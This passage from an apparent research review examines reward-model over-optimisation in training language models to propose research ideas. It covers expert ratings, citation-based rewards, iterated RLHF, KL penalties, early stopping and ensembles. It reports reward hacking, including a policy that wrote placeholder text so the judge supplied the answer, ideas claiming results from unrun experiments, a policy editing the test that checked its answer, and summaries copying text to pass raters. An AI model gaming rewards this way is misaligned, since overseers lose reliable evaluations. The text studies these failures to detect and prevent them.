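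Neutral rewriting did not prevent the damage, since the variant without the quality judge still used rewriting and was still damaged. The effect of rewriting itself is uncertain, because the result of 45 of 76 could be due to chance. The reward model did add something to the quality judge, as Terra preferred the full system to the version without the reward model in 51 of 76 pairs.

These results may not carry over to human researchers. Terra and the quality judge are both language models, and if they give high scores to the same kinds of text, Terra will rate the quality judge's influence more highly than a person would. Both PhD researchers judged only the full system, so there is no human measurement of the taste score's effect on its own.

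### Selecting ideas without training

Best-of-N selection with TIGER's reward model helped surprisingly little. Gu and colleagues had the untrained Qwen3-8B write eight ideas per request and kept the one that Terra's reward model scored highest. These selected ideas lost 60 of 76 comparisons with the trained policy's ideas, as many as single unselected ideas did.

The reward model ordered about 77% of Terra's validation pairs correctly. If its errors were random and Terra's choices matched its earlier ratings, the best of eight should beat a single idea about 80% of the time. The two identical results instead imply a win rate of about 50%, with an interval from 31% to 69%.

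One likely reason is that the reward model had mostly learned to recognise strong generators, which doesn't help when all eight ideas come from Qwen3-8B. Such a reward model could still be useful in training, because a policy can gradually learn to write more like the strong generators, whereas best-of-8 can only choose from what Qwen3-8B already writes. The eight ideas may also have been too similar for the choice to matter, or the change in Terra's task may have affected the result. Its earlier ratings were the sum of seven separate scores, but here it gave only an overall preference.

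Baig and colleagues selected much more heavily when they prepared the proposals for TASTE. For each of 67 research questions, they ran Claude Opus 4.6 twenty times, varying the paper summaries in the prompt to make the proposals more diverse. Each run produced four proposals, giving 80 per question and 5,360 in total. Opus 4.6 then graded them in several stages of best-of-N selection. Between stages, a Claude agent chose a diverse set, and people reviewed it. The final set contained 135 proposals for 45 questions, about one in 40 of those generated.

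The same model wrote and graded these proposals, so the grader may have favoured its own habits. The AI safety researchers who independently rated the selected proposals rarely gave the top score, so heavy selection by a prompted judge produced few proposals that experts considered outstanding. Perhaps hardly any of the 5,360 were outstanding, or the grader may have rejected the best ones. Having researchers rate a random sample of the rejected proposals would help distinguish these explanations.

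### Training for citations

Citations provide far more training data than any group of experts can, which should make the reward model less noisy. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, built 696,758 pairs of paper abstracts, matched by field and publication date, and labelled the one from the more cited paper as better. They used GRPO to train a model, Scientific Judge, to reason about both abstracts and then choose one, with a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one. The version with 30 billion weights chose correctly on 80.6% of 728 new pairs, up from 66.3% before training.

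They then trained a policy, Scientific Thinker, against this judge. The policy reads a paper's title and abstract and proposes follow-up ideas. Because Scientific Judge only compares, Tong and colleagues hold a tournament in which every idea in a group meets every other. A group of eight needs 28 comparisons. Each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

reward = wins / (number of ideas in the group − 1)

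Comparing ideas in pairs avoids having to score each one in isolation, but it hides both progress and exploitation. Every comparison produces one winner and one loser, so the average reward in a group is always one half, however good or bad the ideas are. The comparisons do not penalise a flaw shared by all eight ideas in a group. Developers have to compare new ideas with old ones to see whether anything has changed, because the average reward cannot show it.

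Tong and colleagues report that Scientific Thinker beats its untrained version in an ensemble evaluation. Directly testing a citation-based reward would require future citations, which an idea cannot receive until someone carries it out and publishes the result. A policy can also raise its reward without proposing a better project, by choosing a popular topic or writing a convincing abstract.

In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) tried to remove some of those shortcuts. They took about 100,000 computer-science papers and had a language model extract each paper's research goal and idea but leave out the results. Their reward model uses both to predict which of five bands the paper's citations per year fall into. It predicted the correct band 48% of the time, compared with 28% for GPT-5.

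They also used separate sets of papers for the reward model and the policy, so that the reward model would not score papers it had memorised. TIGER lacks this protection, since at least 244 of its 324 policy-training requests had also been used to train the reward models, although the ideas were new.

Kale and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B to imitate the extracted ideas, then applied a variant of GRPO with a small KL penalty. For 7,472 research goals, three GPT models judged whether each idea was impactful compared with the one in the actual paper:

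| Judge | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33% | 27% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53% | 60% | 82% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3% | 5% | 20% |

With so many goals, sampling error is only about one percentage point, and all three judges favoured the final policy. None of the judges was trained on the citation labels, so in that respect they are independent of the reward. But their estimates of how many of the policy's ideas are impactful differ by a factor of four, and GPT-4o and GPT-5 predicted citations poorly in the reward-model test. The judges may be responding to detail, since Kale and colleagues describe the final policy's ideas as more specific and closer to implementation. Kale and colleagues also caution that language models' judgments only approximate scientific usefulness.

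In one of their examples, the goal was to improve systems that detect when someone is using a photo or mask to fool face recognition. The final policy proposed an architecture with several named modules and wrote that it achieved "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets", although nobody had built or tested it. The untrained model had only described what its method aimed to do. The version trained by imitation already wrote that its method demonstrated an improvement, so such claims may have come from imitating finished papers rather than from the reward.

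The reward model had little chance to learn that such claims are false, because its training data came from real papers and the extraction was supposed to remove their results. The problem resembles the invented pilot result in the 1% example. One example does not show how common the problem is, but counting such claims before and after reinforcement learning would.

### A placeholder that earned full reward

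The clearest documented exploit comes from a reward based on known answers. *Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) extracted research questions from papers accepted at two machine-learning conferences and trained a 14-billion-parameter policy to propose methods for answering them. A prompted judge, which could see the source paper's idea, gave a reward of 1 if the policy's method matched it and 0 otherwise. The KL penalty was again zero.

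In one run, the average reward stayed near zero for about six passes through the data, then rose sharply and was close to 1 by the eleventh. The policy had stopped proposing ideas and instead wrote placeholder text such as "your answer here". The judge, which had the question and the real idea in its prompt, filled in the missing answer while reasoning. It then gave full reward because its own answer matched the real idea.

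Salimi and colleagues discovered this by reading ideas that had received a reward of 1. They had also seen the policy write ideas that were too long, vague, or full of irrelevant detail. To find a more reliable judge, they tried over fifty prompting strategies on 177 examples labelled by seven experts. With a single call to the judge, 85% of the ideas it rewarded deserved the reward. In their final design, two copies of the model debate the match before a third decides. On the test examples, every idea this design rewarded deserved the reward, but it failed to reward 70% of the ideas that deserved it.

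That perfect score is weaker evidence than it appears. The published figures imply that the final judge rewarded only about 17 of the 177 examples. Even with no mistakes among those 17, the true share of undeserved rewards could still be as high as 20%. The team also chose this design because it did well on these same examples. Even a small training run of 320 questions, with eight ideas per question and 15 passes, produces 38,400 ideas. Across all of them, the policy needs to find only one mistake that the judge makes consistently.

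For the final test, Salimi and colleagues had AI experts who were independent of the reward rate ideas for 30 open questions from PhD candidates. On a scale from 1 to 5, the trained policy's ideas averaged 3.43 for novelty and 3.38 for effectiveness, compared with 2.83 and 2.93 for the untrained model's. The trained policy scored lower on feasibility, at 3.13 against 3.29, although the abstract lists feasibility among the improvements. With only 30 questions, that difference could easily be chance.

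The comparison also favoured the trained policy on novelty, because that policy wrote ten ideas for each question and picked the one it rated most novel, while the untrained model submitted a single idea. The scores therefore combine the effects of training and selection. A fairer test would give both models ten attempts.

### Signs of an over-optimised idea

A researcher reading high-scoring proposals can look for specific warning signs. Some of these appeared in trained policies' ideas, while others are problems that Gu and colleagues expected and designed TIGER's penalties or rewriting to prevent:

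| Warning sign | Source | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder text that leaves the judge to supply the idea | Salimi and colleagues | Took over a training run |
| Great length, irrelevant detail or vague generalities | Salimi and colleagues | Seen during training |
| Results from experiments that nobody ran | Kale and colleagues | Seen in a published example |
| Many named modules in place of an explanation | Kale and colleagues | Seen in the same example |
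| Existing work under a new name or with a new application | Gu and colleagues | Expected, and penalised |
| Invented gaps, such as an unsupported claim that no study has tested something | Gu and colleagues | Expected, and penalised |
| Promotional words such as "revolutionary" | Gu and colleagues | Expected, and removed by rewriting |

None of these signs proves over-optimisation, because models that were not trained against a taste model also exaggerate and repackage earlier work. It is more useful to compare how often each sign appears before and after training, or in the top-scoring ideas and in a random sample.

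Such checks need little expert time if the researcher reads the highest-scoring ideas first, as Salimi and colleagues did. If a flaw affects 10% of those ideas, reading 20 gives an 88% chance of seeing it at least once. Anyone can spot a placeholder, but repackaged work is much harder to spot because the reader has to know the paper it came from.

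## Training in rounds with fresh expert feedback

A researcher who finds an invented result in a top-scoring proposal can rate the proposal, add the rating to the reward model's training data, and use the updated model to select proposals or train a policy again. Developers call this online or iterated RLHF when they repeat it while training a policy. It uses scarce expert time well because optimisation pushes proposals the reward model overrates to the top of the ranking, where the expert will read them.

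### Why fresh ratings catch more flaws

In the earlier example, the proxy's top-scoring proposals are the 1% with an invented pilot result. If the researcher has time for five more ratings and uses them on the policy's ordinary proposals, there is only a 5% chance (1 − 0.99^5) that any of them has the flaw. If she instead runs best-of-100 five times and rates the winners, each has a 63% chance of being flawed, and there is a 99% chance (1 − 0.37^5) that at least one is.

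She would have to read 500 ordinary proposals to get the same chance, because the proxy has in effect searched five batches of 100 for her. At TASTE's pace of six minutes per proposal, reading five takes half an hour and reading 500 would take 50 hours.

The advantage depends on how hard the system has optimised. With best-of-10, only about 10% of winners are flawed, so rating five of them reveals the flaw about 40% of the time. Because best-of-N selection doesn't change the policy, a group using it can raise N well above its normal setting just to look for flaws. Reinforcement learning is riskier because the policy has already learned to produce a flaw by the time its outputs reveal it.

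One flaw can also hide another. If proposals with invented results fill the top of the ranking, a second flaw in slightly lower-scoring proposals will become visible only after the reward model has learned to penalise invented results. The researcher may therefore need several rounds, even if each one is small.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) includes a comparison that separates the effect of fresh labels from the effect of more labels. In each of four rounds, a gold reward model with 7 billion weights labelled new outputs for 1,000 requests. In one version of the experiment, each reward model was trained only on the latest round's labels and the policy returned to its starting point each round. The fourth round therefore had no more data than the first, but it still did much better. In the first round, gold reward fell below zero once the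 policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point, while in the fourth it stayed positive even at large distances.

Training on the labels from all four rounds worked better still. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

### From video games to folk tunes

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained policies to play video games and control simulated robots, using people's choices between clips one or two seconds long. They collected these comparisons throughout training. When they instead collected them all at the start, the policies behaved strangely, for example by keeping a rally in the game Pong going endlessly. People needed only three to five seconds per comparison, so continuous feedback took little effort.

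In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to the language model GPT-2. When the task was summarising online posts, people preferred the policy trained with fresh labels over one trained only on labels of the original model's outputs in 71% of comparisons. When the task was continuing a passage in a given style, fresh labels made no difference. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the style tasks may have needed very little data.

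An early attempt with far fewer labels failed. In *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, the writer Gwern describes using Ziegler and colleagues' code to train GPT-2 to write folk tunes in a text notation. Between November 2019 and January 2020, he ran 23 rounds of training and rating and compared about 7,400 pairs by ear, which took more than 40 hours. In a final blind test, he preferred the trained model's tunes in 93 of 210 comparisons, or 44% (his write-up gives 46%). The 95% interval runs from 38% to 51%, so there is no sign that training improved the tunes.

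Gwern suspects he had too few ratings, since Ziegler and colleagues had used 60,000 for summaries. He also thinks his pairs were too dissimilar. Two versions of a tune with the same opening would have made it clearer what the listener was reacting to.

The rounds did expose the main flaw, that the policy kept collapsing into endless repetition of a few notes. But the small reward model apparently never learned that repetition in general was bad, and the policy kept producing new kinds of it. Gwern's long list of banned passages did not stop this. A choice between two tunes contains very little information about what was wrong with the worse one.

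### Ye and Benton's loop

Ye and Benton try to get more information from each judgment by having the expert write a critique as well as a score. The expert in both their experiments is a language model.

In the first experiment, the policy is Qwen3-8B and the task is to write a 1,000-word short story on a suggested topic. Claude Opus 4.1 plays the expert and scores each story out of 100. The experiment uses 500 topics for training and 150 for testing.

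The second experiment is closer to judging research ideas. Claude Haiku 4.5 reads a proposal for an AI alignment project and writes a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment, which one researcher should be able to finish in about a week. The roughly 300 training proposals and 60 test proposals come from the ML Alignment and Theory Scholars programme and the Anthropic Fellows Program. Claude Opus 4.5 scores the plans on a scale where 50 means the work of a median alignment researcher.

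The proxy starts as a copy of the policy's own model, so it is much weaker than the expert. In outline, the loop is:

1. Have the expert write critiques and scores for some of the policy's outputs.
2. Build a proxy from these judgments.
3. Train the policy against the proxy for a fixed number of steps.
4. Have the expert score a small sample of the new outputs. If the average has not clearly fallen, return to step 3.
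5. If it has fallen, stop and collect fresh critiques of the current policy's outputs.
6. Update the proxy with the new critiques and return to step 3.

### Building the proxy from critiques

The first way to build the proxy is in-context learning, which changes the proxy's prompt but not its weights. Ye and Benton give the expert model ten outputs, its own critiques of them, and the proxy's attempts to grade them. They then ask the expert model to write a detailed rubric that would bring the proxy's scores closer to the expert's. In a real project, the human expert could write this rubric.

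Rubrics vary a good deal in quality, even when they come from the same ten critiques. Ye and Benton therefore generate 20 rubrics for stories or ten for plans and average the scores from the best three. To test a rubric, they take 16 outputs for each of 50 or 60 prompts and subtract each prompt's average score from the scores of its outputs, as GRPO does. They then measure how closely the proxy's adjusted scores correlate with the expert's.

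The test requires 800 expert judgments for stories and 960 for plans, though some can come from earlier steps. The rubric needs only ten. Most of the expert's work therefore goes into choosing between proxies and checking for over-optimisation. Trying more rubrics takes no extra expert time, because they can all share one test set.

Ye and Benton also tried putting five complete examples of the expert's grading in the prompt. Some of these prompts matched the expert well at first, but the policy over-optimised against them faster than against rubrics.

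The second way is fine-tuning, which updates the proxy's weights so that it reproduces the expert's whole written assessment, including the final score. This needs a large first batch, because fine-tuning on few judgments made the story proxy agree with the expert less than it had with no training. It took between 1,000 and 10,000 judgments to make up for this drop. For stories, Ye and Benton's lightest setting used 3,000 judgments at first and 1,500 more at each update, while their heaviest used 20,000 at first and 10,000 more at each update.

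A variant of fine-tuning gives the proxy the expert's critique and asks it to grade the output in its own words. The team discards any answer that mentions the critique, then trains the proxy to produce the remaining answers without seeing the critique. The proxy learns to reach the expert's conclusions in a style more natural to it. This worked as well as training the proxy to reproduce the expert's text.

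### Finding the stopping point

With rubrics, the team pauses after every 50 training steps and has the expert score 100 new outputs. Training continues unless the average score has dropped by at least one standard deviation since the last check. A run of 350 steps needs seven checks, or 700 judgments, but the team can reuse them to improve the next proxy. The checks have to be frequent because Ye and Benton found it hard to repair a policy once it had over-optimised.

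The fine-tuned proxies withstood optimisation better, so the team updated them on a schedule instead of looking for a stopping point. It did this every 500 or 800 steps for stories and every 250 for plans. The policy writes 64 stories per step, or 32,000 in 500 steps, and the expert then reads 1,500 new ones in the lightest setting.

It would save many judgments if the correlation between proxy and expert could show in advance when training would stop helping. Ye and Benton derive a formula for this. If a small training step changes each output's probability in proportion to its advantage under the proxy, then:

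change in expert score ≈ η × average of (expert score × proxy advantage)

Here η is the step size. The average is positive if the proxy and the expert tend to rate the same outputs higher for a given prompt, so a positive correlation predicts improvement.

In practice the formula was far too optimistic and usually predicted a rise even when the expert score was falling. Ye and Benton suggest this is partly because scores can collapse suddenly, for example when a policy starts writing incoherent or very long text. The formula averages over what the policy writes now, so a rare flaw barely affects its prediction, just as it barely affects pair accuracy. The correlation is still useful for choosing between similar proxies, but measuring it accurately takes about a thousand judgments.

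### What the experiments found

The paper's abstract states that in-context methods "recover up to 35% of performance" for Qwen3-8B. This is a share of the improvement that direct training on the expert's own scores achieves:

gap recovered = (final score − starting score) / (score after direct training − starting score)

Direct training raised the expert's average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. Recovering 35% of the gap for stories therefore means a gain of about 14 points out of 100. Recovering more than 100% is possible, because Ye and Benton stopped direct training by hand when the outputs began to lose variety.

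| Method | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct training on expert scores | 100%, about 150,000 judgments | 100%, on the order of 100,000 judgments |
| Prompted proxy, never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Better prompts for the policy, without training | 0% | 25% |
| Rubrics, updated in rounds | up to 35%, about 3,000 judgments | about 35%, 30 times fewer than direct training |
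| Fine-tuned proxy, lightest setting | about 80%, about 7,500 judgments | 100%, about 10 times fewer than direct training |
| Fine-tuned proxy, heaviest setting | 100%, about 50,000 judgments | 100% |

The totals of 150,000, 7,500 and 50,000 judgments follow from the published ratios. The expert also helped when the proxy was never updated, by checking for over-optimisation so that the team could keep the policy from before the decline.

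For research plans, updating the rubrics did not help. The updated rubrics recovered about 35% of the gap, compared with 39% from giving Haiku the expert's grading instructions and stopping training in time. For stories, rubrics were much better than the unmodified proxy, but nearly all of the benefit came from the first rubrics. Ye and Benton think the proxy becomes harder to correct through its prompt once the policy has been optimised against it.

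Fine-tuning gave much better results, but it needed more judgments than most groups of experts could supply. Reading 7,500 proposals at six minutes each would take 750 hours, or about 19 forty-hour weeks, and writing the critiques would take longer. Of the settings that worked for plans, the one that needed the fewest judgments used 3,000 before the first update. Neither experiment shows that a group with a few hundred ratings could do well by fine-tuning. The evidence that small batches make the proxy worse suggests that such a group should start with prompting.

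The team also ran each method only once or twice, and identical runs could differ noticeably, so a gap as small as 35% versus 39% may well be due to chance.

### What follows from using a model as the expert

Because Opus stands in for the expert, the percentages measure how closely a policy trained on relatively few of Opus's judgments matches one trained on many. Ye and Benton report no human ratings of the stories or plans. A researcher might think the fully trained Haiku's plans are much better than the original ones, or only that they are more likely to be judged better by Opus.

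A human expert would probably be harder to learn from than Opus 4.1. When Opus 4.1 grades the same story repeatedly, its scores vary with a standard deviation of four to five points out of 100, but it is always the same judge with the same instructions. TASTE's raters often disagreed about facts and priorities, and a proxy trained on several researchers would also have to deal with such disagreements. It would also be hard to find people willing to write thousands of careful critiques.

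Haiku and Opus also come from the same developer and may already judge research in similar ways. This could partly explain why the untouched proxy did so much better for plans than for stories, although Haiku is also a stronger model than Qwen3-8B. If a human researcher's preferences differ more from Haiku's than Opus's do, the proxy will have more to learn.

The most serious limitation is that the same model, Opus, provides the feedback and evaluates whether training has worked. If Opus doesn't detect a flaw, a policy that learns to produce it will appear to have improved.

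### What a critique adds to a score

Ye and Benton also trained a proxy to predict only the expert's scores for stories. They gave it 20,000 judgments at the start and 10,000 at each update, as many as in the heaviest setting, but the policy still over-optimised within 200 steps in every round. Proxies trained on written assessments in the lightest setting recovered about 80% of the gap with less than a sixth as many judgments.

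In the variant where the proxy grades in its own words, giving it only the critique worked as well as giving it both the critique and the score. This is encouraging because human experts may find it easier to explain what is wrong with a proposal than to decide whether it deserves 62 or 67.

An expert who writes "the control group already had access to the treatment" identifies a problem that the reward model would otherwise have to infer from many low scores. Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) make a similar case for written feedback in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, where they train the policy directly on it. Their method matched a standard reinforcement learning method on summaries with 20% of the samples.

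However, the comparison with the score-only proxy doesn't isolate the value of the critique. That proxy gives a number immediately, while the others write out their reasoning first, so some of the difference may come from the reasoning itself. A developer can train that reasoning without critiques, as Tong and colleagues did by rewarding Scientific Judge only for choosing the more cited paper. A fairer test would compare two proxies that both reason before scoring, with only one trained on critiques.

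### Whether to restart the policy

After each update, a group can continue training its current policy or go back to the original one. Continuing saves computing time but keeps any flaws the policy has learned. Wolf and colleagues found that returning to the original policy each time was the most reliable choice. When they continued instead, policies that had over-optimised in the early rounds never recovered, and their average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round.

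Ye and Benton continued from the current policy in their main experiments, but they also tried restarting with the fine-tuned story proxies. Training against the first proxy, which had learned only from the original policy's stories, did not recover the full gap. Training against the second and third proxies, which had seen stories from partly trained policies, did.

The later proxies had also learned from more judgments, so fresh labels may not fully explain their improvement. But all the proxies agreed with the expert about equally well on stories from near the original policy, and the later ones were better only after several hundred steps of training. If the extra judgments had been the main reason, the later proxies should have been better from the start.

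For a group with few ratings, restarting is usually better because it takes more computing but no more expert time. With best-of-N there is nothing to restart, so the group can rescore its existing pool of proposals with the updated reward model and look at the new winners.

### Which outputs the expert should judge

The expert can judge only a small part of what the policy writes, so it matters which outputs she sees. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) had a policy with 9 billion weights write 16 responses to each request. They used 100 small variants of the reward model to predict the preference within each pair of responses, then asked for a label on the pair where those predictions varied most. If the request was to say whether a comment was positive or negative, a choice between "positive" and "Neutral." would teach the reward model much more than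 a choice between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which would teach it almost nothing.

With this selection and an update after every 64 labels, fewer than 20,000 labels matched the result of 200,000 labels collected in advance. The paper also projects a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but that figure extrapolates the curves far beyond the data. The same reward model supplied all the labels and judged the final policies.

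Ye and Benton tried choosing the outputs that the proxy graded least consistently and those where the proxy and the expert disagreed most, but neither method produced better prompts for the proxy than random choice. They picked only five or ten outputs to put in a prompt, and two rubrics written from the same outputs differed more than the selection methods did. Choosing by disagreement would not have saved expert time, since the expert has to judge every candidate first. Christiano and colleagues had mixed results, and on some tasks choosing the most uncertain comparisons made the policy worse.

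With only a few dozen ratings per round, a simple plan is to split them between the highest-scoring proposals and a random sample. Expert ratings of the top scorers show what the proxy overrates. The random sample shows how common each flaw is and may include good proposals that the proxy underrates. No experiment has tested this split on research ideas.

### The price of repeated ratings

The most obvious drawback is delay. Ziegler and colleagues paused training whenever labels fell behind schedule, and they kept at least 1,000 requests waiting with the labelling company to limit these pauses. They also asked for three-quarters of the additional labels by the halfway point.

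Research proposals take far longer to judge than short summaries. If a researcher had to supply Asghari and colleagues' 64 comparisons before each update, she would read up to 128 proposals, which would take nearly 13 hours at six minutes each. Reaching 20,000 labels would take about 300 such updates. Ye and Benton's lightest setting for stories needs only a few updates, but each would require 150 hours of reading. Rounds with research ideas will have to be few and small, or several experts will have to share the work.

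Long rating sessions also tire the rater. Gwern could do about 200 comparisons, or an hour of listening, before he lost concentration, and his task was much easier than judging a research plan.

Rounds also spread ratings over weeks or months, during which experts' standards may drift. A researcher can limit the effect of this drift by making preference pairs only from proposals rated in the same session. She can also check whether her scores have changed by rating a few old proposals again in each round, much as Zhang and colleagues did with their control idea.

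More rounds cannot correct a flaw that the expert does not notice. Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting fresh labels for their summaries, 60,000 in all, but their final policies mostly copied whole sentences from the source text. People rated these summaries above ones written by humans. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, but some labellers also seem to have used it as a quick check for accuracy, so the policy may have learned to pass that check.

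Suppose the researcher recognises only one in five of the invented pilot results and is impressed by the rest. About three of the five best-of-100 winners will have the flaw, and she will rate more than two of them highly on average. The reward model will learn that such claims are usually a strength, and the next round will produce more of them. Another hundred ratings from her would make the reward model more confident in the same mistake.

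Testing the final policy with the same raters would not reveal the problem either. Ziegler and colleagues call such evaluation "perilous" because it shows only that the policy satisfies the raters, not that their ratings capture what matters. A group could ask someone else to spend several hours checking a handful of the winning proposals, looking up the cited work and asking for the pilot data.

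## Limiting optimisation when no new ratings can be had

If experts leave a project or its budget covers only one round of rating, the group can still limit the damage from a flawed reward model by optimising less, by lowering the scores of ideas for which the model's predictions are uncertain, or by correcting the model with other evidence. Experiments tested these remedies on chat requests, summaries, mathematics, legal questions and stories, so it is uncertain how well they would work on research ideas.

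### Penalising or capping divergence

With a KL penalty, training maximises the average proxy score minus β times the policy's KL divergence. The policy that does best on this measure multiplies each output's original probability by exp(proxy score / β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the proxy scores the 1% of proposals with an invented pilot result 3 points above all the others, which it scores equally. The best policy then depends on β as follows:

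| β | Share of proposals with an invented result | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7% | 0.01 nats |
| 1 | 17% | 0.33 nats |
| 0.5 | 80% | 3.2 nats |

A large β keeps the invented results rare, but it would hold back outstanding proposals with the same proxy scores just as much.

A group can set a divergence budget in nats instead of choosing β, and stop optimising when the policy reaches it. Aouad and colleagues' formula gives a budget of 1.0 to 5.2 nats for TASTE's 92 pairs, depending on how informative one proposal's rating is about another. Even one nat is risky in reinforcement learning, because if the policy diverged only by producing more of the invented results, their share would rise from 1% to about 36%. Best-of-7 has about the same divergence but would pick a flawed proposal only 7% of the time, because most batches of seven contain none. A budget is therefore safer with best-of-N,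 where it acts as a cap on N.

The measured effects of KL penalties vary. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found that a β of 0.2 prevented over-optimisation in a 1.4-billion-weight policy but significantly reduced gold reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, used an arithmetic task in which the policy could cheat by editing the test that checked its answer. It cheated more than 96% of the time at every β they tried. They point out that the penalty works on individual tokens, and a cheating answer can reuse most of an honest one's wording. Their largest β was only 0.01, though, and a stronger penalty might have reduced the cheating.

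### Stopping early

A group can also stop optimising when expert judgments of the outputs begin to fall. For best-of-N, it can find that point from old ratings because selection creates no new outputs. Suppose an expert has already rated M ideas for one request and the reward model did not train on them. Number the ideas from 1 for the lowest proxy score to M for the highest. The chance that idea i has the highest score in a random batch of n is:

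C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(M, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a set of a. Multiplying each idea's expert rating by this chance and summing the results gives the average rating that best-of-n would achieve. Coste and colleagues use the same formula with a gold reward model's scores.

For example, suppose the expert's ratings of five ideas, in order of rising proxy score, are 0, −1, 1, 2 and −1. The average rating is 0.2 for a random idea, 0.3 for best-of-2, 0.1 for best-of-3, −0.4 for best-of-4 and −1 for best-of-5. Selection stops helping after best-of-2 because the expert disliked the idea with the highest proxy score. One request is weak evidence. Averaging over TIGER's 80 validation requests would give a usable curve up to best-of-5, but would not show what happens at best-of-80.

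Reinforcement learning produces new ideas that no old rating covers, so a group that wants to use early stopping has to save some of its expert time, and possibly a lot, until training begins. If it compares the policy's ideas with a fixed set, it needs about 194 comparisons to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a win rate of 60% from one of 50% at the usual 5% significance level. That is more than twice the size of TASTE's final dataset, and reading 388 proposals at six minutes each would take 39 hours. If the group instead compares win rates at two points in training, it needs about 390 comparisons at each.

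A group could instead look for a pattern across several smaller checks. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulated a rule that stops training after two consecutive falls in an evaluation score and keeps the best version of the policy. The rule stopped 99% of the runs that over-optimised and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. Signals that are easier to obtain did much worse. For example, stopping when the training loss levelled off caught 38% of the bad runs and ended 25% of the healthy ones.

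These results come only from simulated curves, in which healthy runs kept improving until the end. If a real policy's quality levelled off instead, noise alone would produce two falls in a row about half the time over six checks. Stopping a policy that has levelled off does little harm, but a stop would be less reliable evidence of over-optimisation. Precision, the share of stopped runs that were over-optimising, stayed above 91% when the standard deviation of the noise in each score was below 0.05. If scores run from 0 to 1, as a win rate does, a standard deviation of 0.05 corresponds to about 100 expert comparisons per check.

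Some detectors need no experts during training. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses an automatic detector to stop training when there are signs of reward hacking, where the policy exploits the reward model's errors. With an ordinary reward model, GPT-4 judged the results better than those from a KL penalty. Another option is to split the old ratings in two and train a reward model on each half, one to guide the policy and the other to measure its progress. But Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, warn that two such models may share errors if they start from the same language model, so the second may miss some reward hacking.

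### Training several reward models

An ensemble is a set of reward models that score each output together. If one model overrates an idea by chance, the others may not. Coste and colleagues tested three ways to combine k scores:

- **Mean:** (r₁ + … + r_k) / k
- **Minimum:** the lowest of the k scores
- **Variance penalty:** mean − λ × variance, where λ sets the cost of disagreement

Suppose three reward models score two ideas, and λ is 0.5. Idea A is sound but ordinary, and idea B claims an invented result. The last row shows what happens if all three models overrate B:

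| Idea | Model scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.2, 2.0, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| B, overrated by one model | 5.0, 1.0, 0.9 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 0.48 |
| B, overrated by all three | 4.1, 4.0, 3.9 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.00 |

When only the first model overrates B, taking the mean still selects B, but taking the minimum or penalising variance selects A. When all three models overrate B, every method selects it, and the models' close agreement makes the score look reliable.

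The scores also need a common zero point. Without one, a model might score every idea five points lower than the others, so its score would always be the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small term to the loss that pulls each pair's scores towards zero. Another option is to subtract each model's average score for a request before combining the scores.

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same 46,000 requests, changing only the random starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data. A 7-billion-weight reward model supplied the labels and the gold reward, and in some experiments the team reversed 25% of the labels. With noisy labels, the ensembles' gold reward after best-of-12,500 was roughly 75% higher than the average for single models. Best-of-N showed no over-optimisation when the ensemble used the minimum of the five scores or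 penalised their variance, but it did when the ensemble used the mean.

The 75% is smaller than it sounds, because a reward model's score has no natural zero. In direct comparisons, the ensembles' choices beat the single models' choices about 58% of the time with mid-sized reward models and about 73% with the largest. In reinforcement learning, using the ensemble's minimum score or penalising its variance reduced over-optimisation but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a β of only 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of gold reward. The same experiments suggest that loss on held-out pairs is not a reliable way to pick the safest single model, since the model with the highest loss was not over-optimised while some with lower losses were.

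Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five versions of a language model from scratch, then made five reward models from each. The 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on familiar data. But when two with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 outputs, they chose different outputs more than half the time.

Ensembles of separately pretrained reward models worked best. On a summarising task, their best-of-N choices beat the starting policy's summaries 90% of the time, according to a larger reward model. The win rate was 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 85.3% for single models. Few groups can pretrain five language models, but others could start from models that different developers have released. None of these studies tested that approach with expert ratings.

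Even the most varied ensembles did not end reward hacking. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat policy against one, the share of answers containing lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the source text. All the reward models had learned to favour these features, so there was no disagreement to penalise. The researchers explain that ensembles give useful estimates of uncertainty for borderline cases but underestimate it for outputs far from the training data, where all the models may make the same error.

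When there are few expert ratings, the models in an ensemble are more likely to share errors. If the rated proposals contain no invented results, no model has evidence against them, however many models the group trains. If the expert misread a proposal, every model learns from the same wrong label. Giving each model a different part of the data would make the ensemble more varied, but each model would then learn from even fewer ratings. An ensemble mainly removes errors caused by chance differences in training, and it cannot replace missing expert judgments.

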